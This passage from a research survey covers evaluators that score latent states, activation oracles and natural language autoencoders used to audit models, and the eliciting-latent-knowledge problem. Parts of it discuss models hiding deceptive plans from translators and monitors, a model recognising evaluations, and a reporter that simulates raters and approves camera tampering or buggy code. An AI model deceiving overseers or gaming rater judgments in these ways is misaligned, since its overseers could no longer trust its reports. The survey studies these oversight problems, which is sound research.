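| 0.9 | 1.63 | 61% | 0.37 |

This is more reasonable than treating a choice as equally informative at every noise level. But the method keeps the same winner at every level, so it doesn't handle pairs whose order reverses. If a user chose A for its detail and B had the better layout, the label at t = 0.9 still favours A, only less firmly. The variance is also the same for every pair at a given noise level, although noise must hide a difference in texture sooner than a difference in composition. No one measured how unsure people become as noise increases; Liu and colleagues picked k and σ_u because they worked.

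The network can also undo part of the correction by spreading its scores further apart. Over 1,000 test pairs, the average gap between the winner's score and the loser's grew from 0.27 at t = 0.01 to 1.41 at t = 0.8. With those gaps, the formula gives confidences of about 97% and 81%, so confidence still falls with noise, but much less than in the example with a fixed gap.

Training on many noise levels seems to improve the evaluator's agreement with people a good deal more than the variance rule does. Liu and colleagues compared versions of their evaluator on four sets of human choices. The version trained only on clean pictures agreed with people 64.9% of the time on average. Training across all noise levels with a fixed variance raised this to 70.7%, and adding the variance rule raised it to 71.5%. Nearly all of the rule's improvement came from one test set, HPDv2, where agreement rose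 from 78.7% to 82.1%, while agreement fell slightly on two of the other three. The rule helped more when the evaluator combined its readings of the same picture at three noise levels, raising the average from 70.4% to 72.5%.

DiNa-LRM also did better than the earlier Latent Reward Model, averaging 71.6% compared with 61.7% when both were built on SDXL. But the earlier model was trained on Pick-a-Pic, and DiNa-LRM on about 800,000 pairs from a more recent collection, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the method.

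These tests all use finished pictures. The evaluator adds noise to a picture before scoring it, usually at t = 0.4, because it was most accurate at middling noise levels. Its verdicts are fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the scoring ten times with fresh noise, an average of 6.3% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict for that pair at t = 0.8. But stable verdicts can be wrong, and a finished picture with added noise isn't quite the same as one a generator has half finished.

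### Running the state forward and judging the result

A vector inside a language model can be labeled by its effect on what the model goes on to produce, since it has no finished picture for people to judge. Latent reasoning models work through the intermediate steps of a problem as a series of such vectors, often called latent thoughts, and put only the answer into words. Anyone can check the answer, so researchers let the model continue from a thought and measure how often it gets the answer right.

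You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, trained an evaluator called LatentRM in this way. They used a small model based on GPT-2 that has six latent thoughts before each answer. Switching off random parts of the network made it produce eight different chains of thoughts for each school maths problem. From every thought in every chain, they then sampled many completions and used the share of right answers as the thought's label:

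label = (number of completions with the right answer) / (number of completions)

If 12 of 16 completions are right, the estimated label is 0.75, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 16), or about 0.11. A second thought with a label of 0.60 might therefore be just as good. You et al. used 128 completions per thought, which cuts the error to about 0.04 but requires 8 × 6 × 128 = 6,144 completions per problem. They also dropped problems for which all the chains succeeded or all failed, since those problems don't help determine which thought is better.

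LatentRM learns to score a thought from the problem and the chain so far. Training compares the eight thoughts at each step, which worked better than grading each separately. In use, the model produces several chains, LatentRM adds up the scores along each, and the chain with the highest total gives the answer.

On the standard test set, selection with LatentRM beat a simple majority vote only when the labels came from repeated completions. With those labels, it gave 35.4% right answers, compared with 33.6% for the majority vote. Labelling each thought only by the answer its own chain had reached lowered accuracy to 30.7%. A good thought can lead to a wrong answer by bad luck, so a single outcome isn't enough to judge it.

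Even with careful labels, the benefit was modest. With four chains per problem, LatentRM's selection was right 34.5% of the time, against 34.0% for a single chain without randomness. At least one of the four chains was right 46.7% of the time, so selection with LatentRM gained only 0.5 of a possible 12.7 percentage points.

### How noisy the labels are

In *Latent Thought Credit* (August 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured how reliable such labels are. They trained a reasoning model directly on the average result of several answers from each thought, without a learned evaluator. To test the labels, they sampled 40 answers from each of four thoughts for each of 256 maths problems. They used the average of 32 answers as a reference and tested how well averages of one to eight of the remaining answers could put two thoughts in the same order.

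Before training, averages of eight answers per thought put pairs of thoughts in the wrong order 26% of the time, counting a tie as half an error. After training, the error rate was 44%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had made the thoughts for any one problem almost equally good. The variance between thoughts fell from 0.024 to 0.004, while the variance between answers from the same thought rose from 0.038 to 0.057. Averaging eight answers reduces that 0.057 to about 0.007, which is still larger than the variance between thoughts.

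Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal thoughts does little harm. On average, the thought with the best label was 2.5 percentage points worse than the best one available. More answers per thought also helped in training. With a budget of eight answers per problem, two thoughts with four answers each led to 84.5% accuracy, against 82.5% for four thoughts with two answers each. But the labels lose most of their information once the model is good, so developers would need many more completions to keep improving it this way.

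### One label for a whole chain

It takes less work to label an entire chain by its final answer and let the evaluator learn which patterns go with success. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, did this with Huginn-3.5B, a model that passes its latent thoughts through the same block of the network 32 times before answering. They sampled five chains for each training problem, labeled each chain right or wrong by its answer, and trained a small classifier to predict the label from the latent vectors.

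The classifier's performance is reported as ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right chain scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier came close to 1.0 on SVAMP (school maths problems) and reached about 0.8 on MBPP (short programming tasks). Its performance improved as it received more of the 32 steps, then levelled off.

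Du and colleagues then used the classifier to choose among chains. The probability of accepting a chain with score r is exp((r − r_max) / β), where r_max is the highest score in the batch. With β at 0.1, for example, a chain that scores 0.6 in a batch where the best scores 0.9 has a 5% chance of acceptance. As β approaches zero, the method accepts only the top-scoring chain. They keep β above zero because always taking the top-scoring chain would exploit the classifier's mistakes.

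The improvements for Huginn were small but consistent:

| Test | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 32.6% | 38.5% |
| GSM-Symbolic (school maths) | 26.5% | 30.5% |
| SVAMP (school maths) | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 27.8% | 29.9% |

On SVAMP, accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, although a classifier that separates correct chains from incorrect ones almost perfectly should find a correct answer nearly every time the batch contains one. Probably most batches were either entirely correct or entirely incorrect. The classifier could then score very well by recognising which problems Huginn can solve, even if it could not tell a good thought from a bad one on the same problem. A high ROC-AUC over a mixed set of problems is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned anything about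 the quality of a thought.

Ordinary language models benefited more from the same method, which Du and colleagues applied by treating the vectors at successive layers as the model's thoughts. Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, rose from 30.6% to 53.4% on GSM8K, compared with 41.7% for a majority vote. Classifiers also helped on subjects they had not been trained on. For example, one trained on everyday-knowledge questions improved Huginn's maths.

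*Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of outcome labels further. The model reasons in ordinary text, but the evaluator's input is a compressed version of the model's internal state, with ten numbers for each word or word fragment. The training program copies the final mark to every one of these positions, so a mistake that the model later corrects would get the same label as the correction. In one set of tests, answers averaged about 2,600 positions.

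During reasoning, they nudge the vectors in the direction that raises the evaluator's score. When they nudged every position, the accuracy of the larger of their two models fell from 50% to 45% on one maths competition set and from 32.3% to 30.8% on difficult science questions. When they nudged only the positions where the evaluator's score was low or the model was unsure of its last word, accuracy rose to 60% and 39.4%. One label for a whole text seems to be enough to flag where problems are likely, but not precise enough to guide every step.

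### What an outcome label leaves out

People wrote the problems and the answer keys, and a program produced these labels, so none of them records a human opinion of a thought. Du and colleagues say that hidden states may have no "correctness" of their own, so they define a good thought as one that leads to a right answer. By that definition, a lucky shortcut is as good as sound reasoning if both reach the right answer equally often.

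This makes the labels more objective than human preferences, which is mostly an advantage for maths problems but leaves a gap for oversight. If two thoughts both lead to the right answer 90% of the time, they get the same label, even if one of them also represents a plan to mislead the person who asked. Whether the reasoning happens in the vectors at all is a separate question that requires causal tests.

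Developers could bring human judgment back by replacing the answer key with a reward model trained on people's choices. They would run the original model forward from the state to several finished answers, score each one and average the scores. The label would estimate how much people would like the answers that the state tends to produce. It would miss whatever the raters overlooked in finished answers, and it would still be based only on the results.

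The link between a thought and its label also depends on how the model continues from that thought. A label of 0.75 describes the thought together with the model that completed it, at a particular randomness setting. After further training, the model might continue differently from the same vector, so old labels can go out of date.

### Scoring a predicted outcome

Sampling thousands of completions takes a lot of computation, and trying out that many actions on a physical robot could be dangerous. The alternative is to predict the outcome and score the prediction. A world model is a network that learns how situations develop, usually by turning each moment into a latent vector and predicting the next vector from the current one and the chosen action.

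People can rate recorded clips of a robot, as Christiano's contractors did, and a reward model can learn to predict the ratings from the vectors that represent each moment. The world model then predicts the vectors that would follow an action the robot has never taken, and the reward model scores them, even though no recording of those moments exists. The scores make sense only if a predicted vector means the same thing as an identical vector from a real clip, and if the predicted events would really have followed the action.

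Image generation offers a recent case with rewards that go back to human choices. A diffusion model can act as a rough world model of its own output, because at any step it can jump straight to an estimate of the finished picture. It predicts the noise in the current state and removes all of it at once:

estimated x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a) · predicted noise) / √a

Liu and colleagues used this jump to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The generator ran through most of its 40 steps and then jumped to the estimated picture. DiNa-LRM scored the estimate, and the training program adjusted the generator to raise the score. Over 150 rounds, scores from a separate scorer not used in training also rose, which suggests that the pictures were really improving.

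Jumping to an estimate of the finished picture works here because it happens late in generation. The estimate involves dividing by √a, so any error in the predicted noise is multiplied by √((1 − a) / a) in the estimated picture. This factor is about 10 near the start of generation, at a = 0.01, then falls to 1 at a = 0.5 and a third near the end, at a = 0.9. Zhang, Da and colleagues show that early estimates are too blurred for evaluators of finished pictures to judge reliably. SPO, an older method that depended on such estimates, therefore left out steps above 750, where the method of Zhang, Da and colleagues later made most of its gains.

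Scoring the noisy state directly avoids this error, but it works only if the human choice still holds after noise is added. The estimate is closer to the pictures that people judged, but its score depends on how well the generator predicts the finished picture.

A robot's world model has a harder task because each prediction starts from the previous one. If each imagined step had a 1% chance of a serious error, about 40% of 50-step sequences would contain at least one. A system that picks actions by their imagined scores would also tend to pick those whose scores are inflated by errors, a form of overoptimisation.

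The table sets out what each of these methods takes for granted.

| Method | Source of the label | Assumption that carries it across | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add noise and keep the choice (Latent Reward Model) | Users' choices between finished pictures, filtered by automatic scorers | The preferred picture stays preferred after equal noise | Noise can remove the very advantage that decided the choice |
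| Add noise and lower the confidence (DiNa-LRM) | Human choices between finished pictures | The order stays the same, and certainty falls at the same rate for every pair | Reversed pairs keep the wrong winner, and wider score gaps restore some of the confidence |
| Sample many completions (LatentRM) | Share of completions that match the answer key | A thought is as good as the answers it leads to | Small samples can't separate thoughts of similar quality |
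| Label the whole chain by its answer (Latent Thinking Optimization, Latent Reward Steering) | One right-or-wrong mark from the answer key | Patterns common in successful chains are good ones | The evaluator may only recognise easy problems, and steering every step can lower accuracy |
| Score a predicted outcome (world models, one-step picture estimates) | A reward model that learned from human judgments of real outcomes | The prediction is accurate and resembles what people judged | Early picture estimates are too blurred to judge, and errors build up over long sequences |

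## Can the unreadable state be translated into words and then rated?

A reward model that scores latent vectors directly gives a number without reasons, so a person has little to check it against. Researchers have therefore tried using another model to translate the vector into text, which a person or a simulated rater then judges. If the translation is good, ordinary human judgment applies again. But the translator is also a learned model, and people can't find its errors by comparing the text with the vector, because they can't read the vector.

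### Asking questions about a vector

A language model computes an internal vector, called an activation, at every layer for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about these activations in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained four language models as oracles, each interpreting activations from the version of itself that existed before this training.

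The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one question mark for each activation, and then a question, such as whether a film review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each activation v to the vector h that the oracle has computed for the matching question mark:

new h = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of h and v. Dividing by |v| keeps only the activation's direction, and multiplying by |h| gives it the same length as the vector already there, so its strength doesn't depend on which layer it came from.

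Training requires questions with known answers. Since nobody can read an activation, Karvonen and colleagues took the answers from the text that had produced it, which is another form of label transfer. They used three kinds of task:

- Some questions concerned instructions given to the original model, such as what tone it had to adopt.
- Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement was true.
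- In most examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Any text can supply such examples without human labelling.

The full set had about a million examples. Training an oracle with 8 billion parameters took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave hints about a secret word such as "moon" but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. In a third test, the secret was the user's gender. On one of the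 three secrets, the oracle did worse than a method that didn't look inside the model and only had it continue a sentence such as "The secret is".

They also trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracles for open models correctly named details such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models themselves could answer over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of the information the models had learned. Some of that information may not have been readable from the activations, since simple classifiers reached only 25% on a similar dataset.

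These are good results for a method that needs only a single question, but a translator that finds one in five secret words is far from able to support a safety judgment. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracles often guess wrong and tend to answer even when confidence is low, because the oracles were not trained to express uncertainty.

The tests also relied on training the oracle from a clean original model, which developers may not have if an unwanted behaviour appeared early in training. In later experiments, oracles trained on a model that already had a quirk or a secret rarely identified it.

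### Vague answers and invented ones

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles on more ordinary material, mainly the reasoning of Qwen 3 32B on maths and logic problems. An AI judge classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true at some point in most maths problems. Specific answers were often wrong. For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

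Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blamed part of this on the training questions. Many asked for details that were probably hard to recover from the activations, which rewards guessing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's own reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also gave the oracle five layers at once and made the added activations stronger. These changes, together with a change to the prediction task, raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The answers became more specific and included fewer invented details, but Bauer and colleagues say their oracles still invent things frequently.

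Bauer and colleagues also disputed some of the earlier failures. Jakkli and colleagues had tested whether an oracle could tell when a user's stated preference had swayed the model's answer, and got a ROC-AUC of 0.55 to 0.60, barely above guessing. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a similar task, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right 50% of the time, but ranking cases by the probability it gave to "Yes" produced a ROC-AUC of 0.83. Counting correct answers can therefore understate what an oracle detects. This doesn't clearly explain the earlier result, because a ROC-AUC should avoid that problem unless Jakkli and colleagues computed it from bare yes-or-no answers.

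### Descriptions that have to rebuild the vector

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a translator that needs no questions with known answers. One copy of a language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Christiano's scheme for unreadable codes checked a code by comparing the pictures on either side of it, whereas this method compares the activations on either side of a readable description.

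Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated auditors that could read the descriptions identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the data that instilled it. With other tools, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

Anthropic then used the descriptions in cases where the correct answer was unknown. For 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. That difference is too large to be explained by random invention. But the translator is a capable language model, and it could have recognised a benchmark problem from information about the text in the activations, even if Claude had not. Anthropic's researchers used other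 methods to check such findings.

The descriptions read like an inner monologue, which makes them persuasive. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, explains that the translator inherited this voice partly from early training on text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine a model's thoughts. A penalty kept later versions close to that style. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that descriptions became more informative during training, even though the training does not explicitly reward faithful or even understandable text. Some descriptions still contained details absent from the conversation, such as a phrase about a white jacket. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and puts little weight on any single claim.

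### Scoring descriptions of single neurons

Researchers have also used prediction to test descriptions of much smaller parts of a network. A neuron is a single unit whose activity on each token is just one number. One model looks at the passages that activate a neuron most and writes a short description. A second model, the simulator, reads only the description and a passage and predicts the neuron's activity on each word. The score is how well the predictions match the recorded activity, for example their correlation. With invented numbers:

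| | The | snow | lay | on | icy | roofs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded activity | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "words for snow and ice" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "things in a snowy street" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.70 |

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded the AI oversight lab Transluce, considers this a good template for oversight in general, because good descriptions are hard to write but can be checked easily and automatically. His team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write descriptions, using high-scoring ones as training data. It outperformed GPT-4, which was probably about ten times larger.

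A reader asked whether the describer might have learned to please an AI judge instead of informing people. Steinhardt replied that the score depends on the neuron's real activity, not on a judge's opinion. He conceded that the descriptions were probably still tailored to the simulator to some extent. But his team had compared machine-written descriptions with human-written ones, and when they spot-checked them, the higher-scoring ones did seem better. Spot checks by the developers are fairly weak evidence, but they at least test whether people also find the higher-scoring descriptions better.

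We can know when a neuron is active without knowing how the network uses it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore chose neurons using both automated descriptions and evidence of what each neuron contributes to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million neurons, and nobody could read that many descriptions and form a view of the whole model. A simulated rater would probably have to do it.

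### A judge whose reasons need translating

The methods above translate the states of the model being judged, but the judge's own reasoning may need translating too. Language models that compare two answers often work through a list of criteria in writing first, which is slow. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called LatentGRM to do this work in latent vectors instead of text. On one set of tests, it used an average of 74 vectors, while a comparable judge wrote 660 tokens. Using the majority of five verdicts, the larger LatentGRM chose the preferred answer 69.0% of the time across eight test sets, compared with 68.1% for the judge that wrote out its reasons. It was also six to seven times faster.

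The drawback is that nobody can read why the model prefers one answer. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate interpreter to reconstruct a written assessment from the saved vectors. They compared the interpreter with two other models, one of which saw only the request, the criteria and the two answers. The first column of results gives an F1 score (100 is perfect) for how accurately the reconstructed text labeled each criterion as met, partly met or not met.

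| What the reconstructing model received | Verdicts on criteria | Assessments with every verdict right | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, criteria and answers only | 40.2 | 18.6% | 63.4 |
| The same, plus internal states from replaying the vectors | 69.4 | 33.0% | 68.2 |
| The same, plus the vectors themselves (the interpreter) | 98.9 | 94.0% | 79.2 |

The interpreter's results are very good, but the vectors in this test were made by compressing assessments that another model had written. Recovering that text is easier than reporting reasons that never existed as text. When LatentGRM judges by itself, there is no original assessment to compare the interpreter's output with.

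Yuan and colleagues showed that the judge's vectors influence its verdict. They changed one criterion to favour a particular answer, saved the vectors the judge produced, and replayed them with the original criteria in the prompt. The preference still moved towards that answer by an average of 2.75 in log-odds, enough to turn an even judgment into 94% confidence in that answer. This means the reasons for the verdict are at least partly in the vectors, but it doesn't show that the interpreter would translate them correctly.

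They also gave reconstructed assessments to a model that revises answers. It fixed 80.5% of the unmet criteria, compared with 78.7% when it worked from ordinary written assessments. The reconstructions are useful as feedback, but feedback can correctly identify an answer's faults without describing how the judge reached its verdict.

### Two learned models in a row

Suppose a translator is faithful for 90% of states and a rater is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases. If the errors are dependent, the figure can range from 85%, when the two never fail on the same case, to 90%, when the rater fails only where the translation is already wrong.

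Since the rater alone would be right 95% of the time, adding the translator lowers accuracy by between 5 and 10 percentage points on average. Which cases the translator gets wrong matters more. Suppose that 20 states in 1,000 contain a plan to deceive someone. A translator that is 90% faithful mistranslates 100 states, and those could include all 20. The rater would then read 20 harmless descriptions and approve them, while the average accuracy would look just as good as before.

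A better rater wouldn't help. The rater sees the state only through the text, so if an honest state and a deceptive one produce the same text, they must get the same treatment. Information theory has a general form of this, the data-processing inequality:

I(state; verdict) ≤ I(state; text)

I(A; B) measures how much you learn about B from knowing A. A verdict based only on the translated text can't contain more information about the state than the text does. A rater who also reads the conversation may sometimes guess a fact missing from the text, but that information comes from the conversation rather than the translation.

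An evaluator that scores vectors directly also discards information, but its training pushes it to keep whatever affects the label. The translators above instead learned to predict nearby words or to rebuild a whole vector. If a plan to deceive accounts for a tiny part of the vector, leaving it out of the translation barely changes the reconstruction score.

People may not notice the omission, because a language model that knows little about a state still writes fluent, complete sentences about it. In the first row of the LatentGRM table, for example, the model had no access to the judge's vectors. The wording of its assessments still overlapped heavily with that of the real ones, but fewer than one in five got every verdict right.

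Asking the translator the same question several times helps catch some errors. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. This method also can't catch a mistake that the translator makes every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what number a model was about to produce for several sums, its answer was "the number 10" whether the true result was 138 or −8369.

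### Telling a faithful translation from a plausible one

A translation is plausible if it reads like something the model might have been computing, and faithful if it reports what is in the state. The two are easy to confuse because activations contain a lot of information about nearby text. If a model has just mentioned modular arithmetic, an oracle can recover those words and answer that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic. Researchers call this text inversion. The answer may well be true, but anyone could have inferred it from the transcript.

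Changing the state while keeping the words the same can test whether the oracle's answers depend on the state or only on words it might recover. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen problems that were either complete or missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They took neutral phrases from its reasoning on the complete version and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete one, so the same words came with a different internal state. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. It never correctly identified the missing fact.

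In another test, they edited earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, again keeping the probed words the same. The oracle's answer followed the edit in 8 of 15 cases, but in all eight it repeated a word from just before the probed passage. In the other seven, it gave the old answer or a new wrong one.

A simpler check is to withhold the activations, as Jakkli and colleagues did with questions about politically sensitive facts that Chinese models tend to lie about. The oracle's answers were as good or better without the activations, because it came from the same model family and had already learned the facts. Any translator built from a capable language model needs this check, especially one built from the model it is supposed to explain.

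Researchers can also plant something in the state and check whether the translation mentions it. When Jakkli and colleagues added a faint "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle found it before a language model reading the output could detect any difference. So activation oracles do read something beyond the text. But planted directions may be unusually easy to find, and so may the secrets in the original tests, which other researchers had instilled by further training.

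In the round trip used for natural language autoencoders, one model describes an activation in words and a second model reconstructs the activation from the description. This rewards text that depends on the activation, so a generic description should score badly. But the two models train together, and in principle training could produce phrases that help with reconstruction but mean something else to a human reader. A good score shows that the text carries information about the state, though perhaps not the information a person would take from it.

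### What developers rely on now

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains why Anthropic wants such tools soon. Developers monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning, and this may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

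Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that such tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits the test results fairly well. Investigators can check a worrying description by other means, but a reassuring one could just mean that the translation left out the problem.

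Anthropic is also developing tools that produce less fluent output. The J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, picks out concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. The lens applies a fixed linear calculation at each layer and returns individual tokens, without a second language model to turn them into prose. Someone still has to work out how the tokens fit together, and concepts that the model isn't ready to put into words may not appear.

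## Does the evaluator learn what is true or what a rater would say?

A translator could have full access to a model's internal state and still describe it wrongly, because developers can only train it on answers that people can check. At least two rules fit those answers equally well: report what the state represents, or report what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault.

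### The diamond in the vault

The vault has a camera and a lot of machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system includes a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, an evaluator learns from their ratings, and a search program chooses the plan whose predicted video the evaluator scores highest.

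The owner wants the diamond to be safe, but the ratings depend on whether it looks safe. A plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal or tampers with the camera scores as well as one that stops the thief.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could hardly predict a normal-looking video after a theft unless its calculations accounted for the tampering. They therefore propose adding a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the reporter to answer according to what the predictor has computed. The obvious approach is to train the reporter on simple situations, where people are sure what happened, and hope it stays honest in complicated ones.

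A reporter that uses direct translation reads the predictor's state and puts the relevant part into human terms. A reporter that uses rater simulation takes only the plan and the predicted video as input, and infers what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translation | Rater simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
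| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| The thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show an untouched room | No | "No" | "Yes" |

People can correctly label only the first two situations. Both rules score perfectly on those and differ only in the third, which is the one the owner needed a reporter for.

### Why simulation may be easier to learn

The labels come from people who watched a video and drew a conclusion, so an evaluator that simulates those people copies the process that produced the labels. If the raters ever make a mistake, this evaluator fits the labels better than one that reports what is true. *Split Personality Training* (2026) similarly argues that if someone who sees only a language model's output could have written the training data, the model's easiest strategy is to predict what that person would say.

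Simulation may also be the simpler rule once the predictor is large. Translation needs a rule that connects the predictor's representations to human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the rule for finding the diamond is short, since the reporter can go through the points. If the predictor tracks atoms, the reporter first has to identify which atoms make up which objects. Simulation needs a model of how people reason, which may be big but doesn't grow with the predictor. For example, suppose simulation always has a complexity of 100 units, while translation starts at 10 for the smallest predictor and doubles with each larger one. Translation is simpler for the first four predictors, at 10, 20, 40 and 80 units, but reaches 160 for the fifth. A method that produced honest reporters in tests on small models could therefore fail on larger ones.

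One reason to be less pessimistic is that a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning separately. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalties on computing time one of the more hopeful ideas. They were also looking for a method that works in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be possible, however unlikely. Their argument shows that developers can't assume that a network will learn direct translation, but it doesn't show that real networks learn to simulate raters. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

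### Two theorems about feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument and proves two results. First, if raters make mistakes that a model can predict, a model that scores as well as possible will copy them. Second, if raters make no mistakes in training but would make some later, perfect training scores can't rule out a model that will copy the later ones.

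Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 code samples as correct or faulty and gets 970 right. The other 30 contain a timing bug that appears only when two parts of a program run at once, and she marks them correct because she doesn't know to look for it. A model that labels every sample accurately matches 970 of her labels, while a model that simulates her matches all 1,000.

The training penalty makes the difference look larger. If each model gives 99% probability to its own answer, the logarithmic penalty used for reward models totals about 148 for the truthful model and about 10 for the simulator, so training would strongly favor approving code with timing bugs.

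If the reviewer's 30 errors were instead random slips, unrelated to the code, no model could predict which samples she would get wrong, and the best guess at her label would always be the truth. Reporting the truth and predicting her labels would both score about 970. Training would only lower the model's confidence to about 97%.

To state the first result precisely, let X be what the model can observe, Y the fact that a question asks about, and E the evaluator's best guess at Y. Here, the evaluator is whoever or whatever gives the reward, such as the reviewer. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer equals E and 0 otherwise. Its answer is honest if it is the value of Y that the model itself considers most probable, given X. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some question under some training conditions,

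most probable value of E given X ≠ most probable value of Y given X

Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it gives the best-rewarded answers under all the conditions in question. They show in Theorem 5.1 that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

The first half of the proof follows from the reward, which depends on matching E. The best answer is therefore the most probable value of E, which by definition sometimes differs from the most probable value of Y. The second half shows that the agent is being dishonest rather than making the same mistake as the evaluator. It relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper, that an agent which does well enough under many changes of conditions must have learned an accurate model of its environment.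 Such an agent can work out the truth but gets more reward for a different answer.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 only covers behaviour under the training conditions. A model that tells the truth about everything except timing bugs would also match all 1,000 labels. It might correctly report some other fault that the reviewer has never heard of, while a full simulator of the reviewer would miss both that fault and the timing bugs. The proof doesn't determine which of these models training would produce.

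Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but does make them under some other conditions. If the training strategy is also indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. In the code example, the developers might remove every sample with a timing bug, leaving 970 correct labels. A truthful model and a simulator of the reviewer would then give the same answer to every training question. If a stronger coding system later wrote 1,000 programs, 300 of them with timing bugs, the truthful model would flag all 300 and the simulator would pass them.

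The conclusion depends heavily on the strategy being indifferent, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either agent. The abstract makes the stronger claim that no strategy based only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest one. But a training program might reliably favour direct translation, perhaps because translation takes less computation, and the theorem would not apply if developers knew that it did. The result also gives no probability of producing the simulator, which could happen once in a million times or nearly every time.

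The other assumptions mostly make honesty easier. The developers and the agent share the same set of variables, so both have a concept of a diamond or a bug. Every question clearly asks for the value of one variable. The agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes. Theorem 5.1 also requires that answers affect only the reward, and it holds for almost all environments of this kind. Real systems may not share our concepts, which would make it harder even to define an honest answer.

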